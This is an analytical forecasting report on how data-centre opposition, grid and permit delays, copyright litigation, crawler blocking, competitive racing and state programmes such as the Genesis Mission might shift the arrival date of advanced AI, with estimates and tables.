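Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running advertisements that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so some of these candidates might have won anyway. The Conversation's survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. That may be partly because voters adopt the views of candidates they already like.

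If data centres are blamed for an election defeat, politicians may become more cautious about them, whatever actually caused the defeat. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a Republican campaign memo warning that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one".

### How opposition becomes delay

Most large data centres need a local government to rezone land or approve a plan, and that government can refuse or adopt a moratorium. Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the November elections. That is just over 1% of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. The count doesn't cover the size of the affected projects or how many of the measures have expired.

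Refusals matter much more in places where more AI construction is planned. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large new data centres, but far less AI construction is planned there.

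Residents can also challenge a project after officials approve it. In February the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, and in November about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given proper public notice. The county had approved the rezoning 20 months earlier.

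Developers can sue too. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a moratorium after a developer threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Texas counties can't adopt a moratorium without the state's permission. In many states, the law also protects projects that already have approvals. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes early signs that approved sites are becoming more valuable, since new limits protect them from competition.

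Disputes over electricity bills usually change who pays. In 2025 Ohio regulators made new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the demand that disappeared was probably speculative, so the rule may have helped serious projects by shortening the queue.

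Legislators can also make a state more expensive for data centres. In Texas, 23 state senators support repealing the sales-tax exemption for data centres. The state tax is 6.25%, so repeal might move some projects elsewhere but would hardly make AI unprofitable. Strikes have done little to hold back data centres so far, because construction unions mostly welcome the work.

Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of projects as blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked. The other $46 billion is the full value of the delayed projects, however short the delay. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, which together would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power. Neither total measures how much of this capacity developers built elsewhere.

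A refusal may not even force a developer to choose another site. In August 2025 Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large campus called Project Blue, which would have received city water if annexed. The developer kept the site and switched to cooling that needs much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract within four months of the vote.

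### Getting a large site powered

A developer has to complete several steps before a site can run, though some can overlap. The times below are rough figures for an American site of several hundred megawatts.

| Step | Usual time | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | 3–18 months | Hearings, referendums, lawsuits |
| Grid study, to see what the new demand would overload | 6–24 months | Speculative and duplicate requests |
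| Connection and grid upgrades | 1–3 years, or up to 7 where new lines are needed | Disputes over routes, shortage of equipment |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years from order | Few factories |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | 1–3 years for small ones, 4 or more for large ones | Full order books |
| Air permit for on-site power | A few months to 18 months | Public comment, appeals |

The slowest step in getting power to a data centre differs by region. In northern Virginia it is transmission. The utility Dominion warned in 2024 that new data centres above 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years to be connected. Generation is also short across PJM, the grid that covers all or part of thirteen states, including Virginia. PJM's December 2025 auction secured about 6.6 GW less capacity than its reliability target for 2027–28. Georgia and Arizona mainly need new power stations.

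In Texas, the connection process is the main obstacle for sites that rely on the grid. Developers have asked ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, to connect 474 GW of large loads, more than five times the highest demand it has ever served. The chair of the state's utility commission has said much of this demand will never arrive. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove they control a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

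West Texas also needs transmission lines. A 2023 law cut the time regulators have to consider a proposed line from 365 days to 180. But a bipartisan group of 30 state representatives has asked them to reject a set of very large lines. Ranchers willing to lease land for a data centre may still object to a power line across their pasture.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the grid and paused new connections until the audit was finished. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, delayed Batch Zero, a review of large connection requests (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, and his order to the state's environmental agency set no fixed end date (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt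 on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

The pause did not stop construction that already had approval. At the Stargate campus that Oracle is developing in Abilene, six of eight buildings were finished by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two began operating around 1 November. The grid pause also did not delay projects that generate all their own power. Chevron continued to plan a 2.67 GW gas plant for Microsoft in Reeves County that needs no grid connection.

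The permit freeze was also meant to cover such plants, but some approvals still went through. Two advocacy groups said that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres, though Abbott's spokesman said it had approved no permits. In October the groups found that an automated system was still approving construction permits. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications.

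Abbott lost the election on 3 November. By 16 November, eight weeks after the freeze began, the agency had resumed issuing permits, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. One of the first went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for SpaceX's planned data centre at Starbase. The audit was still unfinished on 3 December, when ERCOT had answers from 95% of projects and planned to finish it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The grid pause was therefore due to last at least four months.

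Outsiders will have trouble judging how many real projects it delayed. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and by 3 December the developers of only six had indicated that they might agree.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on new permits until legislators pass protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the utility commission and environmental agency, but new commissioners need the state senate's approval. Laws passed in the spring would normally take effect on 1 September, so her moratorium could last more than seven months. But after her win she told CNN that she doesn't hate data centres, which suggests she may accept a deal sooner.

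### Ways round the grid and local opposition

On-site gas power is the most common way for data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The investment bank RBC counts about 38 GW of announced gas capacity for this purpose in Texas alone, though several of the largest projects have no customers. Chevron doesn't expect to supply Microsoft until 2028. The Starbase plant would use 35 turbines of about 21 MW each, and small turbines like these usually arrive sooner than large ones.

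Such power often costs more than grid electricity, but AI developers can afford it. Chips cost so much more than the power they use that leaving them idle for months would be more expensive than paying extra for electricity. But gas plants are noisy and pollute the air, which can create new opponents. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of turbines before it had an air permit. It received one for 15 of them in July 2025, after a long dispute with residents.

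Existing grids could supply more data centres if the data centres used less power when demand peaks. Power systems are built to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could serve 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate leaves out many limits on local transmission. Training runs can slow down for a few hours more easily than services that customers are using, and batteries can cover brief reductions in grid power.

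The federal government has tried to speed up approvals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Building on federal land avoids some local zoning fights, but a data centre there still needs power lines, equipment and usually a state air permit.

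In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. He suggested 60-day studies for users that agree to reduce demand when asked. Such rules could help most in Virginia and Ohio, but they would do little in most of Texas because ERCOT's grid is largely outside the commission's authority. They also would not override local zoning. After the November elections, Trump said he would work with states that want data centres, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

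American companies can also build abroad, for example in the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and quick approvals. But exports of advanced chips may need a licence, and the attacks on data centres in West Asia in 2026 showed the physical risk. Days after the elections, Trump threatened to penalise companies that build data centres overseas. Such penalties would make the American shortage worse if local governments kept refusing sites at home.

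### China's faster power build-out

China has much less trouble supplying electricity than the United States. It added roughly 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times as much. Most of it was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But China's electricity consumption rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, enough to run 57 one-gigawatt data centres around the clock. Its government plans transmission lines and data-centre regions together, and residents can do little to block either.

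This advantage does little for Chinese AI while chips are scarce, though cheap power does let developers use less efficient Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. If China's chip production grew quickly, or the United States relaxed its export controls, Chinese developers could probably start using new chips sooner than American developers could.

### From delayed sites to delayed compute

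A simple estimate of the average delay a restriction causes is the share of planned capacity it affects, multiplied by the extra months needed to build that capacity at the same site or elsewhere. Texas has about a quarter of the planned American AI build-out, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). An estimate for Texas has to assume what fraction of these projects a restriction would affect, because many already have approvals or their own power.

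| Restriction | Share of planned US capacity affected | Extra time | Average delay to new US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid pause of 2026, affecting a third of Texan capacity | 8% | 4 months | 0.3 months |
| Texas moratorium from January to September 2027, affecting half | 12.5% | 7.5 months | 0.9 months |
| Limits across many states | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |

The first two figures are probably too high. A developer can often finish its designs and order equipment during a pause, so a four-month halt to approvals may delay a project by less than four months. Developers can also put their chips in other buildings while they wait.

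The effect of public opposition and power permits depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, delaying a building takes almost no computing power out of use, because its chips go elsewhere. If powered buildings are scarcer, the chips wait in storage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company was short of powered buildings, but in October 2026 Microsoft blamed late deliveries by suppliers for its lower spending. The scarcer input seems to vary by company and by year.

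Any delay to advanced AI would be shorter than the delay in compute, perhaps two weeks for each month, because methods would keep improving. The effect would also come later, because a site that misses an approval now would usually have taken at least another year to open. The Texas pause can therefore hardly affect an Automated Coder that arrives in late 2027, Kokotajlo's median date.

Local delays slow national construction once refused projects have nowhere else to go. Suppose developers want to add 20 GW of data centres a year, and the places that accept them could power 40 GW of new ones a year. If places with a quarter of that capacity start refusing, 30 GW remain, and developers lose only the time it takes to move. But if the accepting places could power only 22 GW a year, losing a quarter leaves 16.5 GW, and construction falls 17.5% short of what developers wanted. If American compute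 would otherwise double every year, two years of such shortfalls would put it about two and a half months behind that pace.

The United States may be moving towards the second case. Virginia and Ohio are short of power, the turbines that would let developers avoid the grid are scarce, and more than a dozen states considered limits on large data centres in 2026. Opposition could grow in these states at the same time, since people everywhere worry about electricity bills. But American nuclear power declined mainly because demand for electricity weakened, whereas companies still want far more compute than they have, so they will pay a lot to find or create places that accept data centres.

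Public opposition and power shortages together have perhaps a 15% chance of cutting the data-centre capacity the United States adds by a quarter or more for two years before 2030. If that happened, American compute would fall about three and a half months behind, and advanced AI might arrive about two months late. Weighted by its probability, this risk delays the mean arrival date by less than two weeks.

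## Could copyright suits and closed data slow AI training?

Copyright owners are suing AI developers, and many websites now block the programs that collect text for training. So far this has cost developers money without visibly slowing them. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, the largest known, equals about one month of its compute spending. A court order to withdraw a leading model, or to train without most copyrighted text, could delay developers by months, but one is unlikely before 2028.

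### What a court could order

To train a language model, a developer copies huge numbers of books, articles and web pages. Copyright owners normally control copying, so the developer needs permission unless the law makes an exception.

In the United States, the relevant copyright exception is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains that AI cases mostly depend on two questions: whether training gives the work a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and whether it harms the market for the original. The European Union's exception for text and data mining covers works that the developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has expressly opted out (Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training*). Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

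If a developer loses, a court can impose several remedies.

| Remedy | What the developer loses | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Money for past copying | Small, unless the sum threatens the company |
| Licence fees | Money for future copying | Small, if owners agree to sell at affordable prices |
| Deletion of datasets | Stored copies | Days or weeks, if it can buy legal copies |
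| Withdrawal or destruction of a model | The model, its revenue and the time to train a replacement | Months |

When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models. Replacing a frontier model might take four to six months, and the developer's next model would often depend on the same data. But American judges have to consider the public interest before they issue such an order, and they can award money instead.

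### Rulings so far

| Case | Decision | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, California, June 2025 | Training on books is fair use, but keeping pirated copies is not | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | Covers only thirteen authors |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, US appeals court, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries was not fair use | Damages undecided |
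| New York Times and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft, New York | No decision on fair use by early November | Both sides await a ruling |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Models that memorised song lyrics contain unlawful copies | OpenAI has appealed |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich, 2026 | A music generator's training and outputs broke copyright law | Damages undecided, appeal possible |
| Like Company v. Google, EU Court of Justice | No ruling, but an adviser thinks the law generally permits training | Ruling due within months |
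| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London, November 2025 | An image model is not itself an unlawful copy | Under appeal |

The ROSS decision is the first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, but it doesn't settle the question for chatbots. ROSS used the summaries to compete with their owner, and its tool found existing passages without writing new text. The court expressly distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

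The court also counted lost sales of training licences as harm to the owner. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains why this conflicts with the two California rulings. Any unlicensed use deprives an owner of a fee it might have charged, so a judge who counts that fee as harm has almost assumed that the use needed permission. Baker Botts suggests that lost fees may matter only if a judge has already found the training not transformative. That would still favour chatbot developers, since both California judges considered their training transformative.

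In the New York Times case, publishers claim that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Their best evidence comes from the companies themselves. The head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" (Arab News, *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*). Microsoft's data showed that people clicked through to two newspaper publishers' sites 83–93% less often from its chatbot than from its search engine (Digiday, *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*). The US Justice Department supports OpenAI and argues that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

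The evidence about lost clicks mostly concerns what chatbots tell their users. A court could restrict answers that replace news articles while still allowing training on those articles. OpenAI would then have a less useful product but an equally capable model.

The case will probably also take years to finish. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeals court ruled six years later. Whoever loses in New York is likely to appeal, so a final decision before 2028 would be surprising. A decision in 2028 or later would be too late to affect an Automated Coder that arrives at Kokotajlo's median date.

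Courts in Europe disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court held that lyrics OpenAI's models had memorised were copies, even though the models store them only as probability values. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies (Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*). OpenAI replies that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store texts for retrieval (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026)). London's High Court rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy, but allowed an appeal on that point (Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

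The Munich view is more dangerous for developers because it treats the model itself as a copy. A copyright owner can then try to block the model in any country where the developer offers it, even if it was trained elsewhere. Developers could reduce this risk in future models by removing repeated texts from the training data, since models memorise those most easily. Losing some song lyrics would hardly affect a model's ability to write code.

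The EU Court of Justice may not soon settle whether AI companies can train on copyrighted work. Its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, found no evidence that Google had trained on articles from the Hungarian publisher suing it, so he recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). The court follows its advisers in most cases (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026). Szpunar still thinks the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining generally covers training if owners haven't opted out.

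### Damages and training budgets

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026)). If Anthropic had taken all of that money out of one year's compute budget of about $18 billion, it would have had 8% less compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would have been a delay of about three weeks. But the company could raise more money, so the delay was probably close to zero.

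Losing in court could have cost Anthropic far more than the settlement. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes (Hamit, 2026, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement*). For 482,000 books, the maximum would have been about $72 billion, which could have bankrupted the company in 2025.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). This is a small obstacle, because the judge had ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $30 each, new copies of all 482,000 books would cost about $14 million, plus scanning.

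The New York Times case involves many more works. At $3,000 each, 10.8 million works would cost $32 billion, almost as much as the $35 billion of revenue OpenAI expects in 2026. At the legal minimum of $750 each, they would still cost $8 billion. But the law usually counts a collection, such as one issue of a newspaper, as a single work, so the true count of works may be much lower, and Microsoft could pay part of any award. An award near $32 billion could slow OpenAI but would slow its rivals much less.

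### The price of permission

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licensing deals with publishers, according to an industry representative quoted by Digiday. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years, Google's with Reddit at about $60 million a year and Amazon's with the New York Times at $20–25 million a year. A hundred deals as large as News Corp's would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

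Developers could not afford to license all their training text at the settlement price of $3,000 a book. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. That equals roughly 115 million books, which would cost about $350 billion at that price. If courts required permission for all training text, developers would license a small, valuable part and do without much of the rest. The effect on progress would depend on how much they need the text they go without.

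### How much of the web has closed?

Most websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may visit. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains in three open training datasets. Their sample combined about 3,950 of the largest domains with 10,000 chosen at random, and they used archived pages to follow changes from 2016 to April 2024.

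Over the last year of that period, the share of text on domains that fully blocked at least one AI crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest domains it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among large news sites to nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter, restricting 45% of the text in one dataset, but most crawlers ignore them. The blocking figures count a domain as closed if it blocked any one of several organisations, so they overstate what most developers lost. The largest domains in one dataset blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of their text and Meta from only 4.1%.

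Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training so far. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Many owners never made that choice, since default settings on web platforms and hosting services produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. The true rates are probably a little higher, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that leaves out sites blocking its crawler.

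The sites that block AI crawlers tend to be better sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. According to Lawenda's summary, 60% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, versus 9.1% of the misinformation sites with one. Blocking may therefore harm a model's knowledge of current events more than the amount of lost text suggests.

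Blocking crawlers is also weak protection. A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore, and it can't set a price or reliably separate training from search (*terms.txt*, 2026). A site that blocks training may also disappear from search results, which gives many owners a reason to allow crawling. Blocking a crawler doesn't delete the copies of pages that developers already have.

### Do developers need the missing text?

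A common rule for training is to increase a model's size and its training text at the same rate, so the compute a developer can use well grows with the square of the amount of text. If a developer had no text to spare and lost 5% of it, it could make good use of about 10% less compute. That would be a setback of four weeks if compute grows fourfold a year. Losing 45%, the share that terms of service restricted in one dataset, would set it back ten months.

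Those delays are upper limits, because developers have several substitutes.

- They can reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using new text.
- Models can write synthetic data, such as textbooks, worked solutions and programs. Models trained repeatedly on nothing but their predecessors' output get worse, but mixing in real text largely prevents this.
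- In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. This needs little copyrighted text beyond what the model learned at the start.
- Users supply data that no crawler can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic train on many consumers' conversations unless the users opt out, though privacy law limits this in Europe.

Recent progress suggests that these substitutes work. Progress sped up with reasoning models, which developers train partly by trial and error, even as websites restricted access to their data. The gains are most convincing in coding and mathematics, the skills an Automated Coder needs most. Expert writing and records of real work are harder to replace in law, medicine or management, where a program can rarely check the answer, so Lifland's worry about data shortages fits these fields better than coding.

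### Small developers and training abroad

Copyright suits and closed data threaten small developers most. They have less money for licences, less user data to train on and often no old copies of pages that now block crawlers. Damages depend largely on how many works a company copied, so a start-up and a technology giant that used the same pirated library could face similar claims. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up sued by Thomson Reuters, has shut down. Academic researchers suffer too, because sites that block commercial developers often also block public archives. Restrictions could strengthen the frontier companies by reducing competition, although those companies are also the most attractive to sue.

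Copyright law differs between countries, which gives developers a reason to train abroad. Getty dropped its claim about training in Britain after Stability AI's witnesses testified that all the training had taken place on servers elsewhere (Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019. A company can rent servers in another country without moving its staff, so a strict law in a small market would do little to delay advanced AI.

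Courts and regulators are making it harder for developers to avoid European copyright claims by training elsewhere. The Munich court ruled on training that Suno did in the United States, and applied American fair-use law itself, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to respect copyright opt-outs, wherever they train.

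A strict American ruling would be harder to avoid, because most of the largest data centres are in the United States. Curry reports in *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini* that the Justice Department argues such a ruling could give foreign rivals an advantage. That concern makes Congress or the president likely to step in before a ruling stopped frontier training.

There is perhaps a 5% chance that before 2030 American courts will force several leading developers to withdraw models or stop using most unlicensed text. If that delayed advanced AI by four months, the risk would delay the mean arrival date by less than a week.

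## Could rivalry or a government programme bring the date forward?

Rivalry has already sped up AI, but forecasts based on recent trends include most of that effect. More rivalry would make advanced AI arrive sooner mainly if developers dropped precautions they would otherwise have taken. A single American project with most of the country's AI chips might save about seven months if it worked well from the start, but a badly run takeover could cancel that gain. There is no public sign of such a project in the United States or China.

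### How competition speeds up AI

Companies that fear falling behind raise more money for chips and staff. They spend less time testing models and release them earlier, which brings in revenue and user data sooner. They also resist rules they think would help a rival, and governments worried about other countries often agree.

These effects are smaller than they look. If two companies bid for the same chips, the price rises and only one company gets them. The world gets more chips only once the higher prices have paid for new factories, which takes years. Shorter tests save a few weeks per model, and the company's own researchers can often use a model before its release.

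### A simple race

Suppose two companies are close to building a very powerful AI. Each can go fast, with a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins both, or spend six extra months on safety, which lowers the chance to 10%. The company that finishes first wins. Each values winning safely at 100 points, a safe win by the other at 20 and a disaster at zero. The follower has good reason to go fast, because it can win only by doing so while the leader takes the extra six months. The table shows the leader's average result if the follower goes fast.

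| Leader's head start | If the leader goes fast | If the leader is careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 14 |
| 3 months | 70 | 14 |
| 9 months | 70 | 90 |

A careful leader with a three-month head start loses the race and gets 70% of 20 points. With a nine-month head start, a careful leader still wins and gets 90% of 100 points. If neither company has a head start and both go fast, each wins half the time.

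The leader therefore speeds up only when its head start becomes shorter than the time the precaution would take. If a follower closes the gap from nine months to three, the leader skips the precaution and the AI arrives six months sooner. Closing the gap from 20 months to nine, or from three to one, changes nothing. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within the American lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. It might not fit within one American company's lead over another, and several waits in a row could use up either lead.

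Two evenly matched companies would each get 54 points instead of 42 if both were careful, but either could then get 70 by going fast. Neither would be tempted to do so if each valued a safe win by the other at more than about 56 points, though each would still have to trust the other to be careful. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, supports a slowdown but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In this model, his advice works for a company with a long lead but not for one in a close race.

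Real companies don't know exactly how far ahead they are, so their caution would shrink gradually as a rival got closer. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a similar model in which teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. If a company already uses every chip it can get, a close rival can speed it up only by making it move chips and staff away from safety work. A company very far behind may stop racing and copy the leader instead.

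### Did race pressure change decisions?

The clearest case of a launch brought forward came in January 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to DeepSeek's release of R1. Google reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, about two months later.

There is also some evidence of shorter safety tests and weaker commitments. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some safety testers only days with new models, while one tester of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. That month it revised its safety policy to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to meet certain conditions, such as announcing the change publicly, and the clause doesn't show that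 the company has lowered its standards in practice.

Companies have also spent more in response to rivals' successes. In June 2025, two months after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory.

Most of these decisions affected when companies released a model, not when they could build it. A company can bring a launch forward by weeks only if the model is nearly finished. Meta's investment could have affected capability more, but it mainly moved people and data from one company to another. Companies can also resist race pressure for a while. In the 2026 halts, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models despite what it called a real competitive cost.

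Pressure to win the AI race has also affected politics. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to block state AI regulation for ten years, but the ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejects a pause in AI development because other countries would continue. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal (quoted in Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

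### The costs of racing

Rivalry slows the field when companies hide their results and repeat each other's work. Suppose 30% of a developer's research compute goes to experiments that a rival has already run. If the developer could read the rival's results instead, it would have 43% more compute for new experiments. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the developer would speed up by about 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows how much work they duplicate, and some repetition helps catch mistakes.

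Abiri argues that countries gain little by dropping safeguards to get ahead, because any lead disappears within months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This gap is in test scores, which don't convert easily into time, but the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found also suggests that leads are short.

A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI starts to improve itself quickly. In Gan's baseline, progress from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months, and half of that progress comes in about the last three months. A country six months behind would therefore be less than halfway to TED-AI when the leader reached it.

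The United States already leads with its present safeguards in place. Existing rules have had no visible effect on the pace of frontier development, so removing them would probably add only days or weeks to the lead. Abiri is convincing on this point, but less so when he says that regulation often helps innovation. His examples include environmental standards for cars, but studies of Europe's data protection law found less investment and fewer new apps.

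### Forms of state support

Governments can support AI without running it. The table lists the main options, from the least to the most control.

| Form | What the government does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Buys AI services, or promises to buy them | Revenue for developers |
| Subsidies | Pays part of the cost of chip factories, data centres or research | Money now, chips years later |
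| Fast permits | Shortens reviews or offers public land | Data centres and power |
| Shared national computing | Provides computers that many researchers can use | Compute for universities and public laboratories |
| Single centralised project | Puts the leading companies' chips and staff under one programme | A larger share of existing compute for one team |

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million is less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026, so government purchases barely affect how much the company can spend. Subsidies for chip factories are much larger. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States.

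In November 2025 the White House also announced the Genesis Mission, a government research programme. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the programme selected 297 projects in its first year. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it mostly applies AI to science and does not try to build the most capable model.

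The Genesis Mission's funding is also modest. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The agencies' total is less than 1% of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, but Congress had not passed a budget by the end of November. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang mentions reports that the office of Darío Gil, who runs the mission, is diverting other research funds to it, though Gil disputes this.

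Genesis could eventually help to produce better chips or cheaper energy, but probably too late to affect a milestone expected before 2030. In October 2025 the department also announced plans for a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A large company cluster has as many, but scientists in many fields would share the department's machine.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has even less to do with building AI. President Trump created it in October 2026 to keep America ahead and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Clayton leads it, and the other members KUNR names also run or help run federal agencies. Financial Express reports that the group has 120 days to write a report and will not be a research laboratory. A related task force at the Justice Department coordinates law enforcement and advises on proposals to promote innovation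 "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither group supplies developers with chips, but the task force's advice could lead to lighter rules.

China's government gives its chip industry much more direct help. Its third national chip fund, created in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), though funds like this invest over many years. A separate fund for AI, announced in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan. Local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. In August 2025 the central government published an "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for using AI throughout the economy but no budget for frontier models.

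More money can't quickly solve China's main problem, which is a shortage of advanced chips. There is also no public sign of the merger of leading Chinese AI developers that *AI 2027* predicted.

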